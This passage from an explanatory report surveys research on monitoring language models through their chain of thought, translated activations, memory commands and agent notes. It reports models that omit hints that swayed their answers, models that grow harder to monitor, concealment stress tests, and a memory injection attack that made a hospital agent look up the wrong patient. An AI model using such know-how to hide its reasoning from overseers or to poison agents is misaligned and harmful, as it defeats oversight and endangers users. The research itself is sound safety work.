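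*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures of legibility and coverage, which roughly match decoding and completeness. Measuring them separately is useful because a fluent chain of thought can still leave out reasons, and readers notice omissions less easily than gibberish.

### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

Researchers can test whether a model uses what it writes more easily than whether a DNC uses its slots, because they can edit the text directly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model was an early chat assistant, and its reasoning averaged only four sentences.

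In one test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the answer no longer changes after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not produce it. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue, and checked whether its answer changed.

Each test's score is 0 if the edits never change the answer and rises toward 1 as they change it more often. The table gives the scores for five of the eight sets, with the model's accuracy in percent.

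| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The first and last rows fit the argument about working memory. The model could answer the easy science questions without writing out its reasoning, so it had little need for the text. On algebra it often failed without writing, and the full reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time.

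One algebra problem shows a model depending on its written reasoning. The problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population owns at least four. The model correctly worked out 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but not in the question. The model continued from the altered reasoning to 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%, even though the question still gave the correct figure of 24%.

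The logic puzzles fit less well, because cutting the reasoning often changed the answer even though writing it improved accuracy by only one percentage point. The model seems to have followed its text without benefiting much from it. So a text can affect the answer without being necessary in Korbak and colleagues' sense, and accuracy gains are a poor measure of how much a model relies on its text.

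An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which requires reading the text carefully. If a step was removed, the model could also have worked it out again from the question, as probably happened in Levy and colleagues' example with the 60-meter sprints.

Lanham and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations of why reasoning helped. Replacing the reasoning with strings of dots, some as long as the longest reasoning, did not raise accuracy above the level without reasoning. The dots gave the model extra computation and cache space, so these alone do not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. Both results come from a model that had not been trained to use dots or hide a code.

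They also found that larger, more capable models relied less on the written reasoning in most of their tasks, and that models relied on it less for easier addition problems. We would expect both results if a model writes out its working memory only when its layers can't do enough computation without it.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Editing the text can show whether a model uses it, but not what the text leaves out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested for omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the suggested answer because of the hint, the hint had evidently influenced the result, so a complete chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on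 average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Unlike the model that Lanham and colleagues used, these models were trained to reason at length. But the task doesn't force them to write down the hint's influence, because noticing that a professor prefers A takes very little serial computation. The experiment therefore tests whether models tend to reason aloud when they don't need to. Its result is a serious warning about any influence simple enough to act within a single pass through the layers, which could include much of what an overseer cares about.

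The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In general, though, *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, and that a monitor does better with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

An omission doesn't make the rest of the text irrelevant, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. A model might read a hint for C, write a plausible argument for C that never mentions the hint, and then answer C because of the argument. To detect such cases, the researchers took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each of them with three dots. They counted a chain as faithful if the answer then changed:

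$$F = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat{y}_{\text{dots}} \neq \hat{y}_{\text{original}}, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Calling such a chain faithful seems too generous. The model used the text as memory, since the text carried the decision to the answer, but the reader gets a false idea of why the argument favored C. The log of the 2014 associative recall network similarly recorded a stored code but not how the controller produced it.

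### Models that need to write less

Since then, models have become better at reasoning without writing. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They estimated how easy a model is to monitor by measuring what it can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

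Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, which means they predicted text better, also reasoned better without writing. Some changes to the architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

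The link with perplexity makes sense because much human writing skips steps. When a model has to predict the result of a calculation the writer did elsewhere, it gets better by learning to do the calculation internally. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the correlation and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

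Anthropic has seen the same trend. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

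The main difference from the 2014 argument is that a transformer's capacity for unwritten reasoning improves with the same training that makes it useful, while a feedforward controller has no memory of its own however long it is trained. A test showing that one model relies heavily on the text is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that explicitly training a model to produce a more informative chain of thought made it easier to monitor, and links the gains to greater faithfulness. Nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. Korbak and colleagues caution that directly rewarding certain properties of the text could make it a less accurate reflection of how the model reaches its decisions. Gulcehre and colleagues' penalty on reading unwritten cells carried a similar risk.

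### Feeding back vectors instead of words

Writing a token throws away most of what the top layer computed. Latent reasoning avoids the loss by returning the vector itself. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced a well-known version called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Normally, a model converts its top-layer vector $h_t$ into a token and then converts that token into the next input $x_{t+1}$. During latent reasoning, Coconut skips the token:

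$$x_{t+1} = h_t$$

The next top-layer vector then depends directly on the previous one, as in the recurrent update $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, which gives the transformer a hidden state. Its cache still gains one entry per step, so a log would show how many steps the model took and which entries it read, but the reader would again have to interpret vectors.

The researchers first trained Coconut on written reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with vectors. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Coconut solved 97.0% of a set of logic problems that require planning, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On grade-school mathematics it did worse, solving 34.1% compared with 42.9%. The researchers suggest that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. If so, holding several steps at once makes the vectors both useful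 and hard to read.

Looped language models increase unwritten reasoning in a different way, by running the same layers several times before producing each token, as the Sokoban network did before each move. Looping adds no new path from the top layer of one token to the bottom layer of the next, so long enough chains still require text, but the model can do more steps before it has to write. If the three-layer model runs its layers four times, it can do 12 steps per token and solve the ten-step problem without writing anything.

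More loops don't always make a model harder to monitor, though. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two small models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, with four, six and eight loops. More loops lowered the scores for a monitor that read only the chain of thought, but only on one group of tasks in logic, science and engineering, and only in stress tests, which included instructing the model to conceal something. Scores on the other five types of task stayed fairly stable.

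When the monitor saw only the models' actions, the effect also depended on the model. On one task involving judgments, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller model's score from 93.5% to 31.8% but raised the larger model's slightly, from 95.6% to 98.7%. Evidently, a model that can reason silently won't necessarily do so, at least among models this small.

GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover). OpenAI's own tests found that its chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on those tests, predicts that monitoring the chain of thought will probably never be easier than it is now. But the loops may not have caused this decline. Wang, Low and colleagues found that better pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning, so comparing two generations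 of models can't separate the effect of looping from that of pretraining. Separating them would require two models that differ only in whether they loop.

### Translating activations into text

If more of the reasoning stays in vectors, researchers can try to translate the vectors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model for this. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector from a middle-to-late layer and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

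$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector, AV is the verbalizer, $z$ is its description of $h$, and AR is the reconstructor. An advantage over ordinary probes is that researchers don't need to know what a vector means. The trained pairs of verbalizer and reconstructor account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors, so the descriptions are incomplete.

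The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so two models rewarded for reconstruction could settle on a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that led to each vector, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

In one of their examples, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. This suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. However, the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and, unlike the simple Sokoban probes, might have produced the rhyme on its own.

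Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations at the line break. When they scaled this difference up enough, the second line of the poem no longer ended with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or that the translation may not preserve it perfectly.

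The descriptions have also helped with debugging. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

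But the descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage doesn't mention. The researchers find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. These rules help an investigator who is looking for leads, but they are less helpful when the investigator needs a specific detail, such as which of two files a model is going to delete.

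A chain of thought and a translated activation can look alike on the page, but the model takes only the chain of thought as input. An error in a chain of thought can therefore become part of the computation, as the mistaken 20% did, while an error in a translation misleads only the investigator.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers instead of writing sentences about them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. They are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

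### Models that issue memory commands

Some language models have an external memory in the older sense, which they write to and read from with explicit commands. In *MemLLM*, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to use a store in which each entry has two entities and the relation between them, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). As the model reads a document, it adds entries with write commands. Later, just before writing an entity's name, it can issue a read command with one part missing, such as "Marie Curie, place of birth", and the matching entries appear in its text.

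This record is as easy to read as any covered so far in this report. A person can see when the model wrote an entry, what the entry contained, what the model queried and what the query returned, and can correct a wrong entry by editing the text. With a Neural Turing Machine's memory slot, a person can see when the model wrote to it, but little else.

Modarressi and colleagues report that the trained model misses some relations in the documents and gets others wrong, so the store is still incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. They deliberately used this imperfect store when training the model to read, so that training would match later use. A model trained this way may learn not to rely fully on what it retrieves. It may have learned where Marie Curie was born during pretraining, or the fact may be a few lines up in the text. If the model used one of those sources instead, the read would appear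 in the log just before the word "Warsaw" without having caused it. Changing the entry to "Vienna" would show which source the model uses.

### Agents' notes

AI agents that work on long tasks keep freer notes, such as a plan, a list of failed attempts, or records of how they handled earlier requests. These notes matter most when an agent starts a new session, because its cache is gone, along with anything it worked out but didn't write down. Apart from changes to its surroundings, such as edited files, only the notes can carry information about the task from one session to the next. Between sessions, the agent therefore resembles a feedforward controller more closely than a transformer does within a session, and the argument for completeness applies almost unchanged.

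Within a session, the notes have the same weakness as a chain of thought. The agent can read a note but then act on something else in its cache. It may also write notes that justify a decision it has already made.

Studies that alter or delete stored records show that agents depend on them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, varied which records of past tasks an agent added to its memory and which it deleted. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. This helped when the record was good, but mistakes in the records spread to new tasks, and the agent could then store them again. Agents performed better when they were selective about what they kept.

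Security research provides more direct evidence, because an attacker has to predict how a changed record will change behavior. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues used ordinary-looking requests to make agents store misleading records. In one agent that answered questions about hospital patients, these records caused it to look up a different patient when another user later asked about the targeted one. These attacks usually succeeded.

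In both studies, the agents retrieved records as worked examples for a similar task, and language models readily imitate examples. The results are good evidence that the records influence behavior, but weaker evidence about notes that an agent writes to itself mid-task. A closer test would be to stop an agent halfway through a task, change one fact in a copy of its notes, and start two new sessions, one with the original notes and one with the edited copy. If the notes are the agent's real memory, its behavior should differ where that fact matters and stay the same elsewhere.
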